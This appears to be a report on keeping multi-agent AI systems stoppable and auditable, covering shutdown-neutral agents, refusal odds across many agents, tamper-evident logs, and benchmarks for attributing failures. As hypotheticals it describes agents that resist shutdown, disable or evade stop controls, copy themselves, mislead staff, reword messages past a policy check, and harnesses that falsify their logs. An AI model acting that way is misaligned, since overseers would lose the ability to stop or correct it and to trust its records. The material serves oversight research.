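Even where neutrality works, it can make an agent reckless, because the agent ignores how its actions affect when it is shut down. For example, a neutral agent could have a choice between earning $1 honestly and stealing $2, where stealing would almost certainly get it shut down before it received a much larger payment. It would still steal, unless its goal also counted against theft. Staff could shut it down and retrain it only after the theft.

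Thorstad objects that neutrality also makes agents less useful. He describes a grid in which an agent can extend its run from two steps to five to collect more coins. A neutral agent divides its choices evenly between the short run and the long one, however many coins the long run offers. Cullen and colleagues measure usefulness against the best possible result for each run length, so their scores do not reflect this loss. Thorstad notes that Cullen and colleagues are aware of the problem.

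### Asking a hundred agents to stop

The off-switch game and Thornley's theorems each deal with a single agent. *Human Control* (2023) defines shutdown more broadly, as complete only when an AI system and any subagents have stopped, so halting only the firm's planner would not count as a shutdown. The paper also separates the agent's decision to obey from the shutdown itself.

A small chance of refusal adds up over many agents. If each agent honours a stop order with probability 0.99, independently of the others, the chance that 100 agents all stop is

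0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

So in nearly two cases out of three, at least one agent keeps running. With ten agents the chance that all stop is about 90%, and with a thousand it is less than one in 20,000. For 100 agents to stop together 99% of the time, each could refuse only about one order in 10,000.

However, copies of one model are not independent. They share the same weights, including any flaws from training, and often work from similar instructions. They will not all respond identically, because their contexts differ and a model's output is partly random. The table shows how much this dependence matters. In every row, a randomly chosen agent honours the order 99% of the time.

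| How 100 agents respond to a stop order | Chance that all stop | Average number still running when some refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Each responds independently | 37% | 1.6 |
| All stop in 95% of situations; in the other 5%, each refuses with probability 0.2 | 95% | 20 |
| All respond identically | 99% | 100 |

Similarity between agents makes a complete stop much more likely, and staff can learn something about the other copies by testing one. But it also makes any failure much larger. Staff may be able to deal with one or two remaining agents by hand, but probably not with a hundred. They also cannot rely on the other copies to report the refusal or help end it, because they have the same flaw. Using models from several developers would probably reduce the risk of a total failure, but it would make a refusal by at least one agent more likely.

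Messages between agents can also make their responses depend on one another. In the off-switch example, a robot that thinks staff make the wrong choice 10% of the time accepts the order. If another agent persuades it that the figure is 20%, deferring is worth only 6.8, so it acts instead. One agent's mistaken argument could lead a whole group to refuse in this way, and an auditor would need their messages to find out why.

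POST alone would not make an agent accept the shutdown of other agents either, because it concerns only the length of the agent's own run. Suppose staff want to stop the mail agent, and the planner gets more done while the mail agent is running. This is true however long the planner itself runs, so a planner that is neutral about the length of its own run can still have a reason to protect the mail agent. If staff ordered both to stop, the planner might try to prevent the mail agent's shutdown even if the mail agent were neutral about it. Developers would have to train agents to accept one another's shutdown as well as their own.

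### What a stop from outside adds

Those who favour training agents to accept shutdown can argue that it makes agents resist less often, works where no outside control reaches, and preserves the agent's help in finding unfinished work. Those who favour an external stop can answer that nobody can yet verify what an agent has learned. Training may have failed in a way that appears only when the agent is confident that staff are wrong, which is when staff most need to be able to stop it.

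Both arguments are sound, and neither is a reason to leave out the other measure. Suppose that trained agents contest one stop in 100, and that the external stop fails in one contested case out of 20. Then one stop in 2,000 fails. If untrained agents contested half of all stops, one in 40 would fail. If the agents were trained but there were no external stop, and every contested stop failed, one in 100 would fail. Multiplying the two rates assumes that the external stop is equally reliable against every agent that resists. A more capable agent may be better at defeating it, so the combined failure rate could be higher than one in 2,000.

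In terms of the off-switch game, an independent shutdown path removes the robot's option of acting regardless of the human. The robot's estimate of e then no longer affects whether it stops, and staff can shut it down even if it is certain that they are mistaken. Sometimes they will be mistaken, and the shutdown will work just as well then, because the path gives them the decision without improving their judgement.

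A stop that doesn't need the agent's consent works only while the agent can't tamper with it. If the mail agent can change the program that ends its process, or issue itself a new login after staff revoke the old one, it can block the stop, and shutdown again depends on its consent. The same is true if it has started a copy on a machine that the stop doesn't cover. The stop would need protection even from Thornley's neutral agents, because an agent with no objection to shutdown could still disable a single control by accident while working. Several separate controls make it less likely that one accident blocks them all, provided they don't share a fault that could disable them all.

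An agent that cannot reach the shutdown controls may still be able to influence the people who decide when to use them. Thornley lists hiding unwelcome behaviour and giving misleading arguments among the ways an agent could prevent a shutdown, and neither requires access to the controls. If staff at the firm learn what the mail agent is doing only from its own reports, it can keep them from ordering a shutdown.

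## How records of agents' messages are made and protected

Staff who don't want to depend on the mail agent's own reports need other software to record what it does. That record is useful only if it contains the facts an auditor will later need and the agent can't change it.

### What a useful entry contains

A useful entry records the time, the sender, the receiver, the earlier event that triggered the message, the permission the sender used and the data the sender had read. It also includes either the message's content or a hash of it, which is a short fingerprint computed from the content. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces a 32-byte hash from an input of any length, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash.

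For the leak at the three-agent firm, where staff only wanted to tell a courier a delivery date, the entries might look like this:

| Entry | Time | Sender and receiver | Content | Trigger | Permission used | Data read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:14:02 | Staff to planner | "Tell the courier when customer 217's delivery is due" | None | Staff login | None |
| 2 | 09:14:05 | Planner to records agent | Request for the delivery date | 1 | Assign tasks | Entry 1 |
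| 3 | 09:14:09 | Records agent to file store | Command to open file 217 | 2 | Read customer files | File 217, version 6 |
| 4 | 09:14:12 | Records agent to planner | The whole file | 3 | Reply to planner | File 217, version 6 |
| 5 | 09:14:20 | Planner to mail agent | Instruction to email the courier, with the file pasted in | 4 | Assign tasks | Entries 1 and 4 |
| 6 | 09:14:31 | Mail agent to courier | Email with the customer's details | 5 | Write to outsiders | Entry 5 |

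The trigger column links the six entries into a trace, so an auditor can follow the email back through entries 5, 4 and 3 to the customer's file. The planner asked only for a date, the records agent replied with the whole file, and the other two agents passed it on. No agent exceeded its permissions. The auditor can also follow the trace forward from entry 3 to find everyone who received the details.

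If the log stored only hashes, an auditor with a copy of file 217 could still confirm that entry 4 contained exactly that file. Entry 5 would be harder to check because the planner added its own instruction to the pasted file, so the hash of the combined text would not match the hash of the file alone. Software would have to hash the pasted part separately.

The trigger is the hardest field to fill in correctly. A harness has access to the model's whole input but cannot determine which parts influenced the output. If it lists every part, the trace includes many irrelevant links, for the same reason that labels spread too far. If it asks the agent which parts mattered, the list is shorter but may be wrong.

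Each of Nian and colleagues' five conditions for an auditable system corresponds to a question: what happened (action recoverability), what the context was (lifecycle coverage), whether an action broke a rule (policy checkability), who was responsible (responsibility attribution), and whether the auditor can trust the record (evidence integrity). They argue that a system can meet any four and still fail the fifth. For example, a log that shows a database call without the query or the result covers the action but does not let anyone reconstruct it.

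Many logs record only the steps that succeeded, which makes it easy to lose context. In one example, a policy check blocks an agent's email, the agent rewrites it, and a person approves the second version. If the log holds only the email that was sent, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent followed the rules from the start or reworded its message to get past the check.

Most of the logging systems that Wang and colleagues surveyed recorded the inputs, outputs and timing of individual steps, but fewer recorded permissions or the connections between agents. They warn that later analysis cannot faithfully restore evidence that a system did not record at the time.

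### Where software can observe the agents

Software can capture events at several places, and each gives a different view of the leak.

| Capture point | What it shows | What it misses | Who could alter the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own report | The agent's account of its actions and reasons | Anything the agent omits or gets wrong | The agent |
| The harness | The model's full input and output, and its tool calls | Effects outside the harness, and anything its code fails to write down | Whoever controls the harness, including an agent that can edit it |
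| A message gateway | The sender, receiver and content of each message that passes through | Shared files, the delivery calendar and messages sent by another route | Whoever runs the gateway |
| The network or operating system | Connections, programs started, and files opened or changed | The agent's task and reasons, and often the content of encrypted traffic | An administrator of the machine, or an agent with an administrator's rights |

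A gateway at the firm would record entries 2, 4 and 5. The operating system of the machine that holds the files would record entry 3, and the mail server would record entry 6. None of these three records depends on the agents' honesty, but someone has to join them. The operating system's record might show only that a certain program opened file 217, and all three agents may run inside that program. Wang and colleagues note that records captured from outside need extra information to connect them to a particular agent, and that few systems combine these records with the fuller context available inside the harness. One tool they reviewed, AgentSight, monitors both a program's exchanges with the model and its effects on the operating system, without changing the program.

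The choice also determines whether software can intervene. A gateway or harness can hold a message until a check finishes, but a program that only watches the network may detect a leak just after it happens.

### What the standards cover in 2026

Records from different agents are easier to join when every agent uses the same field names. OpenTelemetry, an open project for monitoring software, publishes conventions for this. Its basic unit is the span, which records one operation, its start and end, and the larger operation it belongs to. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* define spans for creating an agent, invoking an agent, running a workflow and executing a tool. Separate conventions, listed in OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems*, cover model calls and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), through which agents use tools.

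Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, advises that when one agent hands work to another, the calling agent should record the call. The receiving agent then records its own work under its own name. At the firm, the planner would record that it called the records agent, and the records agent would record that it opened the file. This gives an auditor two accounts to compare, provided that different software writes them.

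Such a trace is mainly a tree of calls, so it may not show where information went. For example, it would show that the planner called the records agent and later the mail agent, but not that the records agent's reply went into the mail agent's instructions, unless the spans also held the content of the messages.

OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI are still changing. According to Greptime (2026), which makes a database for monitoring data, every release from version 1.37 to 1.41 altered them. Version 1.37 renamed the field for the model's provider, 1.39 added MCP, and 1.41 split the span for invoking an agent into two kinds. In May 2026 the AI and MCP conventions still had "Development" status, meaning they were not yet stable. A more recent guide by TrueFoundry, another vendor, describes a separate repository for the AI conventions, with the same status. OpenTelemetry tells makers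 of tools built on version 1.36 or earlier not to switch versions by default, so two agents that both follow the conventions may use different names for the same field.

Agent2Agent (A2A), the protocol agents use to give one another tasks, is more settled. The Agentic AI Foundation reports that version 1.0, the first stable specification, came out in March 2026. It added signed agent cards, which describe what an agent can do and how to reach it. The signature helps others check which agent they are dealing with, but it does not prove what that agent later wrote in a message.

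A2A gives messages, tasks and conversations identifiers that an auditor can use to link records, but the protocol does not keep those records itself. Google Cloud's *Package a2a.v1* describes commands for sending and streaming messages, but none for fetching or listing them later. Software can fetch a task, but the answer comes from the agent that handled it. A firm that wants an independent copy of each message has to save it in transit.

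The protocol also leaves out what happens inside each agent. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* calls this "opaque execution", and it lets different companies' agents work together without revealing their thoughts, plans or tools. If the firm's records agent belonged to a contractor, however, the firm would see the request and the reply but not which files the agent opened in between.

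*Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a fuller structure called Agent-BOM, named after the "bill of materials" that lists a product's components. It is a graph whose nodes represent either lasting things, such as models, tools and stored memories, or temporary states, such as goals, decisions and actions. An arrow between two nodes shows that one read the other, invoked it or sent it something. Nodes and arrows also have attributes, such as the sender and receiver of a message, whether the receiver authenticated the sender, and whether the content arrived unaltered.

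The auditor finds a suspicious node or arrow in the graph, follows the arrows back to its source and forward to its effects, and checks the attributes along the path against a rule. At the firm, the auditor could start with the message that contained the whole file, trace it back to file 217 and forward to the courier, and check whether a rule allowed that path.

Li and colleagues built the graph for OpenClaw, an agent system they ran on GPT-5, and staged four kinds of attack. In one, an attacker altered a message to one of two agents working with a planner. The graph connected the altered message to that agent's changed goal and then to the other agent, which had accepted the changed task. The researchers reconstructed all four attacks but reported no detection rates and no tests on harmless runs. The study therefore shows that the graph can represent such attacks, but not how often an audit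 would miss one or raise a false alarm. The researchers also assume that the software that collects and stores the evidence is secure.

### How a log can reveal later changes

One way to protect stored entries is to link them in a hash chain. Software hashes the first entry, joins that hash to the second entry, hashes the result, and continues in the same way. If H is the hash formula and ‖ means "joined to", then

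h₁ = H(entry 1)
h₂ = H(h₁ ‖ entry 2)
hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ entry i)

Suppose someone later changes entry 4 to show a delivery date instead of the whole file. This changes h₄, which goes into h₅, so h₅ and h₆ change too. An auditor who noted the original h₆ will see that the new one doesn't match.

The chain alone would not protect against someone who can rewrite the whole log. They could change entry 4 and recompute the last three hashes, and the chain would still look valid. They could also delete entry 6, since the first five entries form a valid chain by themselves. So the firm has to keep a copy of the latest hash somewhere this person can't change it.

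Checking one entry against the latest hash can take a long time, because the auditor needs every entry after it. A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, makes the check much shorter. With eight entries, it works as follows:

1. Software hashes each entry, which gives eight hashes.
2. It joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which gives four.
3. It repeats this to get two hashes, and once more to get a single hash, called the root.

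To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the firm gives the auditor the entry and three hashes: the hash of entry 4, the hash covering entries 1 and 2, and the hash covering entries 5 to 8. The auditor hashes entry 3 and combines the result with each of these in turn. If the final result equals the root the auditor already holds, the entry is the same one that was in the log when the firm computed the root.

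Proving that an entry is in a log of n entries takes about log₂ n hashes, because doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to the proof. For a log of about a million (2²⁰) entries, the proof needs 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. A similarly short proof can show that today's log contains yesterday's log unchanged. The firm can also prove to an outside auditor that a single entry is in the log without revealing the other entries, which may concern other customers.

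Nian and colleagues rank log protection on a scale from 0 to 3. At level 0, anyone with access can change entries unnoticed. Level 1 prevents deletion and reordering, level 2 adds a hash chain, and level 3 adds digital signatures that an outsider can check. These levels concern what happens to an entry after software has written it. If the harness wrongly records that the records agent sent only a date, even a level 3 log will preserve the false entry.

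### Comparing a harness's record with an outside one

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave the coding harness aider a hash chain over its own log, then made aider write false records as it ran. In 14 runs, aider left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence that the model had never produced. The hash chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

Errors of this kind also occur without interference. SWE-agent, another coding harness, sometimes rejected a reply from the model because of how the reply requested tools, then saved neither the reply nor the rejection. This happened in 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5, and the saved records showed no sign of a gap. Dai and colleagues compared 365 unaltered records with outside evidence and judged that 33 would mislead a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent. The incidents of July 2026 also involved falsified transcripts.

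In one study, a language model examined the code of 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three kept an append-only log, and the other 13 had nothing comparable. A model from another vendor also found no framework whose records could be checked this way.

Careful reading does not reliably reveal whether a record has been altered. Dai and colleagues ran five harnesses on 14 coding tasks and gave the records to language models from three vendors. The records were useful enough for the models to identify the fault that the coding agent had worked on in 74% to 91% of runs. But when the researchers changed one item in a copy of each of 115 records, one of the best-performing models flagged only 49% of the altered copies, along with 5% of the originals. Human readers, by majority vote, flagged 37% of the altered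 copies and 10% of the originals.

Comparing two records worked much better. Dai and colleagues kept a ledger, outside the harness, of everything that passed between the harness and the model, every program that started and every file that changed. Software then compared the ledger with the harness's record item by item. An item found only in the ledger suggests that the harness left something out, while an item found only in the harness's record suggests that it invented or changed something.

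The researchers fixed the comparison rules before the first of 84 runs with GPT-5.5. In those runs, the method found 64 of 66 alterations. The check for invented or changed items flagged none of the 84 unaltered records, while the check for omissions flagged 15, all because of SWE-agent's missing replies. On an earlier set of records, the method found 109 of 115 alterations. It also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records when it ignored only the differences the researchers had listed in advance, and one after they added more to the list.

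The ledger needs both its log of exchanges with the model and its log of programs. In one experiment, the harness changed a failed test result to a pass before showing it to the model, so the log of exchanges contained the same false result as the harness's own record. The log of programs had captured the original result, which exposed the change in all 11 runs that had a failed result to hide.

Dai and colleagues also gave a language model the comparison rules and asked it to add items that the software would miss. The model found one weakness, and after the researchers fixed it, all 50 further attempts failed.

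The ledger can be trusted only if the harness can't write to it or reach the model by another route. In the GPT-5.5 runs, the researchers enforced this by blocking every other network connection. They also had to assume that the ledger's operator was honest, but they could check the ledger against the model provider's own copies of all 708 model calls, which matched it exactly.

The coding tasks in these tests took no more than seven minutes each. At the three-agent firm, the ledger would also have to cover the messages between agents, the shared folder and the delivery calendar.

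### Signatures, timestamps and machines that check one another

When two agents exchange messages, each can keep evidence of what the other sent. The planner can sign its request with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If the records agent's software keeps the signed request, the planner can't later claim that it asked for something else, and the records agent can't invent a different request. The signature shows which key signed the message, but the message may still be false. The harness or other software around the model usually holds the key, and a faulty harness can sign a message that the model never wrote.

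To help establish when an entry existed, the firm sends its latest hash to an outside timestamping service, which adds the time from its own clock and signs the result. This proves that every entry the hash covers existed by then, although the events described may have happened at other times or not at all. If the firm does this once a minute, someone who gains control of the log can rewrite without detection only the entries made since the last timestamp. Dai and colleagues use a public timestamping service for their ledger.

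PeerReview, which Andreas Haeberlen, Petr Kouznetsov and Peter Druschel introduced in 2007, combines these methods so that machines can check one another. Each machine keeps a hash-chained log of the messages it sends and receives. It attaches a signed copy of its latest hash to every message it sends, which commits it to the log up to that point. Other machines, acting as witnesses, collect the signed hashes, obtain the log and check that the machine has not shown different versions to different partners. They then run a correct copy of the machine's program on the logged inputs and compare the outputs with those in the log.

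If the firm used such a system and the records agent's log lacked entry 4, the signed hash sent with the reply would expose the omission. If both agents left the message out of their logs and did not disclose the signed hash, the witnesses would not detect the omission. The last step of PeerReview is also hard to apply to language models because it assumes that the same inputs always produce the same outputs. A model's output is usually partly random, so a difference between outputs would not prove that an agent had misbehaved.

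### Using protected records to assign responsibility

*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) combines signed messages with a method for identifying which agents caused a harmful outcome. Each message lists the earlier messages its sender acted on and the effect the sender intends. A recorder stores the messages and seals each batch with the root of a Merkle tree, and the operator, insurers and regulators can all keep a copy of that root. When something goes wrong, software first rules out any command whose effect never reached the outcome. It then re-runs the events without a given command to see whether the outcome changes. If either of two commands alone would have caused the harm, each gets a responsibility score of one half.

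In the main test of Audita, a planner, three solvers, an aggregator and a verifier worked on school maths problems. The error in the responsibility scores was 0.159 for the version of Audita that did not know the correct answers, and 0.589 for a language model that read the logs and named one culprit. Part of this gap arises because the language model could name only one agent. Nearly all the failures had more than one cause, because the aggregator was supposed to catch the solvers' mistakes.

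When the researchers forged entries in an unsigned copy of the log, the method blamed an innocent agent in all 450 tests. Forged entries in the signed log had no effect, because the software ignored every entry that failed the signature check. When the researchers deleted entries, the method reported a range of possible scores instead of a single score, and the range always included the true one.

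The method works best when investigators can repeat the events exactly. That requires fixed model weights and settings, which a firm that rents its models from a provider may not control. On 184 existing logs that no one could re-run, a reduced version of the method named the right agent in 40.8% of cases, while language models that read the same logs did so in 41.3% to 51.1%. The record must also be complete. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination off the recorded route, the method failed to assign part of the responsibility, though it did not shift any to innocent agents. They have so far tested the method only on simulations and maths problems, not on real robots or business systems.

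Sometimes an auditor has text that a group of agents produced but no log, for example because someone copied the text into an email. Nian and colleagues describe a method for such cases that adds a faint statistical pattern to each agent's choice of words as the agent writes. In tests with four to six agents, the method matched about 82% to 87% of the text to the right agent. In a harsher test without agent identifiers, it matched only 22% to 24%. The method can suggest which agent wrote a passage, but it can't show which files the agent read or whether it broke a rule.

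### What full records cost

Recording and checking each step adds little delay compared with the time a model takes to answer. Aegis checks every tool call before it runs and writes a signed, hash-chained log entry. Nian and colleagues report that this added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls, whereas a model call typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in the test and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. The attacks were a selected set, so the test is better evidence of the delay than of how well Aegis would stop a new attack.

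A firm also has to decide what happens when the log is unavailable. If every message must wait until its entry is stored, all the agents stop when the log fails. If messages can go ahead, the agents may do unrecorded work during the failure. The three-agent firm could reasonably hold outgoing emails and let internal requests continue for a short time, since only the emails reach outsiders.

Storage grows quickly because a model usually receives the earlier conversation again at each step. Suppose an agent makes 50 model calls and each one adds 2,000 words. The agent has handled 100,000 words of new text, but the 50 inputs together contain

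2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 2,550,000 words

A log that saves every input in full is about 25 times as large as one that saves each new passage once and refers back to it. In Dai and colleagues' GPT-5.5 runs and the later runs under the same rules, the ledger had to hold only 1.08 times as much data as the records it checked. The stored ledger took up 2.78 times as much space as those records, because two of the harnesses rewrote their whole file at every step and the researchers kept each version.

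Privacy is a harder problem, because a complete log brings together data that the firm had deliberately kept apart. At the three-agent firm, anyone who can read the whole log may see the contents of the files, the emails and the staff's requests. Removing the content makes the log safer, but then an auditor cannot tell that entry 4 contained the whole file. Wang and colleagues recommend finding out which fields each kind of audit needs and collecting only those.

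One compromise is to put the hashes in the protected log and the content in a separate encrypted store with stricter access. The firm can then delete a customer's data, once any legal retention period has passed, without breaking the hash chain. Someone could work out a delivery date from its hash by hashing every likely date and looking for a match, so software should add a long random value to the content before hashing it and keep that value in the encrypted store. After the firm deletes the content, an auditor can use the hash only to check whether a copy that someone else kept is genuine, and only if the random value has survived with that copy.

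## How well people and software can read the records

Even a complete log is of little use if nobody can find the important entries. Suppose a large group of agents exchanges 70,000 messages, a number on the scale of the 2026 incidents. At 30 seconds each, one person would need

70,000 × 30 s = 2,100,000 s ≈ 583 hours

to read them all, or nearly 15 working weeks. Thirty seconds is optimistic, because many messages make sense only next to the ones they answer. METR, which evaluates AI models, had 1,300 transcripts to read when it investigated one of those incidents. Fifteen people could read the messages in a week, but each would see only a fifteenth of them. At the three-agent firm, the records agent's reply and the email to the courier might go to different readers, and neither would see the leak's whole route.

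### How software narrows the search

The simplest aid is a rule, such as "flag any email to an outsider that no staff member approved". Software can apply a rule to every entry and get the same answer each time. But a rule catches only what its writer thought of, and it works only if the log has the fields it checks. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a test in which researchers ran existing agent logs through a rule-based monitor. The monitor caught most attacks but also flagged 29.3% of harmless runs, because the logs rarely recorded approvals and never recorded times.

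Software can also draw a graph of who contacted whom, with a point for each agent and a line between each pair that exchanged messages. Without reading any messages, an auditor could see that the records agent had started writing directly to the mail agent. The graph would not show whether those messages were improper.

Anomaly detection software learns what ordinary runs look like and flags departures from them, so it needs no list of forbidden actions. However, unusual steps are often harmless, and harmful ones can look ordinary. In *ReCast*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested OAT, a method that learns from successful runs and looks for the step in a failed run that departs from them. On one set of failed runs, OAT found the step that caused the failure 31% of the time, compared with 11% for random guessing. On another set, it found the step 10% of the time, which was worse than the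 16% for guessing.

A language model can read the agents' messages and answer a question such as "did any agent pass on more than the task needed?", even if nobody foresaw how the messages would be worded. It is slower and more expensive than a rule, and its mistakes are harder to predict.

### Why most flags can be false alarms

Suppose that 70 of the 70,000 messages matter. A classifier, which is software that sorts messages into relevant and irrelevant, finds 90% of the relevant ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

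0.90 × 70 = 63 relevant messages flagged
0.01 × 69,930 ≈ 699 irrelevant messages flagged
63 ÷ (63 + 699) ≈ 8%

Only about 8% of the classifier's flags are right. It wrongly flags just one irrelevant message in 100, but there are 999 irrelevant messages for each relevant one, so it raises about ten false alarms for every relevant message.

The classifier is still useful because a person could read the 762 flagged messages in a little over six hours, though they would not see the seven relevant messages the classifier missed. A second stage of review can reduce the false alarms, and the table assumes this stage keeps 90% of the relevant messages it receives.

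| Review | Relevant messages left | Irrelevant messages left | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier only | 63 | 699 | 8% |
| Second stage rejects 95% of the false alarms | 57 | 35 | 62% |
| Second stage rejects only half of the false alarms | 57 | 350 | 14% |

The second stage makes the flags much more reliable, but the two stages together miss 13 of the 70 relevant messages, while the classifier alone misses seven. The results in the last row could occur if both stages used the same model, because wording that caused an error in the first stage would probably cause the same error in the second. The second stage is less likely to repeat the first stage's mistakes if the first uses a rule and the second a model, or the first uses a model and the second a person.

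### Which agent failed, and at which step

Researchers have mostly tested automatic readers on failure attribution, which means identifying which agent caused a failure and at which step. The tests use runs that have already failed. Researchers compare the software's answer with human annotators' judgement or with an error that the researchers planted.

Who&When, the first benchmark for tracing failures in groups of language-model agents, appeared in 2025 and contains 184 failed runs. Shah and Kathrotia report that the best of its three original methods found the step that caused the failure in only 14.2% of cases. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites early results in which a model that read the whole log at once identified the responsible agent in 51% to 54% of cases and the step in about 13%.

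Scores have risen since then. The table shows the best results from Chen and colleagues, Jin and colleagues, *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) and *AgentTrace* (Wang, 2026).

| Test | Source of the result | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, 184 runs | Deng and colleagues | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Who&When Pro, 300 text runs | Deng and colleagues | 85.4% | 80.3% |
| Who&When Pro, 1,251 text runs | Jin and colleagues | Not reported | 91.4% |
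| TraceElephant, 220 runs | Chen and colleagues | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| AgentTrace's own test, 550 synthetic runs | Wang | Not reported | 94.9% |

Step accuracy varies from 33% to 95% largely because the tests differ. *Who&When Pro* (2026) contains 12,326 failures, each made by replaying a successful run exactly up to some point and then injecting an error. The correct answer is therefore known, but the task also seems easier. Jin and colleagues found that a random guess picks the right step in 26% of the Who&When Pro runs they used, compared with 6% of the runs from hand-built systems in Who&When.

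Jin and colleagues' method, ReCast, also had an advantage on Who&When Pro, because they trained it on other runs from the same benchmark. ReCast looks for signs of an error in a language model's internal activity as the model processes the transcript. When they trained it on a separate set of runs, it found the right step in 45% and 33% of cases on the two parts of Who&When. A firm without a large set of its own past failures, each labelled with its cause, should expect results closer to these.

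AgentTrace links each action to the same agent's previous action, the messages it received and the data it used. It then works back from the visible error and ranks the possible causes. Its test runs had only 8 to 15 actions and one planted error each, and Wang planted 60% of the errors at the second or third step. An action's position in the run was enough on its own to find 87.3% of all the errors. Wang argues that early planning errors matter more in practice, but a method that relies so heavily on position could do much worse when errors occur elsewhere in a run.

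Deng and colleagues' method, DeFA, relies more on content. It links each step to the earlier steps whose results it used, marks steps that may have broken the task's requirements, and traces the origin and effects of each suspected error. A language model then chooses the decisive error. In one run, the agents had to count the films that appeared in both of two rankings. One agent retrieved a correct table, a second overlooked *Demon Slayer* when comparing the rankings, and the final answer was five instead of six. DeFA correctly traced the error to the comparison.

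### Why the step is harder to name than the agent

One reason is that there are more steps than agents to choose from. In a 30-step run at the three-agent firm, a random guess would name the right agent one time in three and the right step one time in 30. Near misses are also common. When Deng and colleagues had a model read whole Who&When transcripts at once, it named the exact step in 17.9% of cases but came within one step in 46.7%. An investigator can still use a near miss by reading the neighbouring steps.

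The effects of an error may also appear much later. In Magentic-One, one of the systems Chen and colleagues studied, an orchestrator directs a fixed set of specialised agents. The researchers' software identified the faulty step in 52% of cases when the error came in the last third of the run, but in only 8% when it came in the first third. Early mistakes, such as a bad division of the task, often caused no visible trouble until later work failed.

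Missing records also reduce accuracy more for the faulty step than for the agent responsible. When Chen and colleagues removed the agents' inputs and the system description from the logs, one method's accuracy fell from 66% to 54% for the agent and from 30% to 17% for the step. An output shows what an agent did, but without the input a reader can't tell whether the agent made the mistake or received bad information. Chen and colleagues judge that at least 21% of the failures in Who&When cannot be reliably attributed from its logs, which contain only outputs.

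Even experts disagree more about the step than about the agent. Before Chen and colleagues' annotators discussed the difficult cases, their agreement was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as the cause. Who&When defines it as the earliest error whose correction would have made the run succeed. In the leak at the firm, that is the records agent's reply containing the whole file. Chen and colleagues define it as the point when failure became inevitable, taking each agent's role into account. If the mail agent's job included checking outgoing emails, the failure was avoidable until it sent this one, so they would choose the email. An auditor should state which definition they used, because the two lead to different repairs.

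Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, raise the more basic objection that someone who only reads a finished transcript can't distinguish what caused a failure from what merely occurred alongside it. In a collection of attacks on agents, they found that 84.9% of the successful attacks had reached the agent through a response from an outside service. That route was used in 84.6% of all the tasks, so its high share among successful attacks doesn't show that it is especially dangerous.

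One proposal is to restore the agents to the moment before the suspected cause, change only that part of what the agent sees, and let the run continue. Chen and colleagues tried a simpler kind of re-run, and step accuracy rose from 30.3% to 33.3%.

Replaying a run from a saved state can also mislead. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored 24 saved states of a test environment in which tools failed at random. With a low failure rate, 9 of the 24 continuations differed from the original run, and with a higher rate, 20 did. They differed because the saved states omitted the current position in the sequence of random numbers. Five copies restored from the same state always matched each other, so comparing copies would not have revealed the problem. Once the researchers also restored the position, every continuation matched the original. This test did not involve a language model. Where a model's own randomness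 rules out an exact replay, a firm would have to compare many repeated runs.

### Checking what passes from one step to the next

Shah and Kathrotia, who work at Google, try to make attribution easier by recording more during the run. They argue that serious failures often occur when the harness moves information, for example from a web page into the model's context or from one agent to the next. Ordinary logs record model calls and tool calls but often omit what changed in between. Their method, state-transfer auditing, creates a record at eight kinds of transfer.

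| Transfer | What can go wrong | What the software checks |
|---|---|---|
| A web page or file enters the model's context | It contains hidden instructions | The label showing its source and how far to trust it |
| The harness shortens an old conversation | The summary drops a restriction set by the user | Whether names, numbers and restrictions survive |
| An agent saves a note to long-term memory | The note contains unverified material | Where the material came from |
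| An agent uses a tool | It reuses an old approval | Which approval it used, and how many times |
| An agent gives another agent a task | The recipient gets permissions that the sender lacks | The recipient's permissions against the sender's |
| The harness undoes a failed step | The model's server still holds data from that step | Whether the restored files and the server's data belong together |

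Other studies that Shah and Kathrotia cite suggest that these failures are common. In one test, programs that shortened conversations kept an average of 17% of the user's restrictions. In another, data left on the model's server after a step was undone changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though it no longer appeared in the request to the model.

Most of the checks are simple comparisons that don't need a language model. Paraphrased restrictions do need one, because checking whether a summary kept the original meaning requires understanding the text. The model judges whether the meaning was kept, and a fixed rule uses its answer to determine whether the summary may replace the original.

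Shah and Kathrotia tested the method on 240 runs that they built themselves, half of them harmless and half with an injected fault.

| Records available | Faults detected | Harmless runs flagged | Right step named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trace in the OpenTelemetry format | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Transfer records, simple checks only | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
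| Transfer records, all checks | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

Without the fields that link each piece of content to its source, the full method identified the right step in only 48.3% of the faulty runs. Those fields do the same job as the "data read" column in the firm's log.

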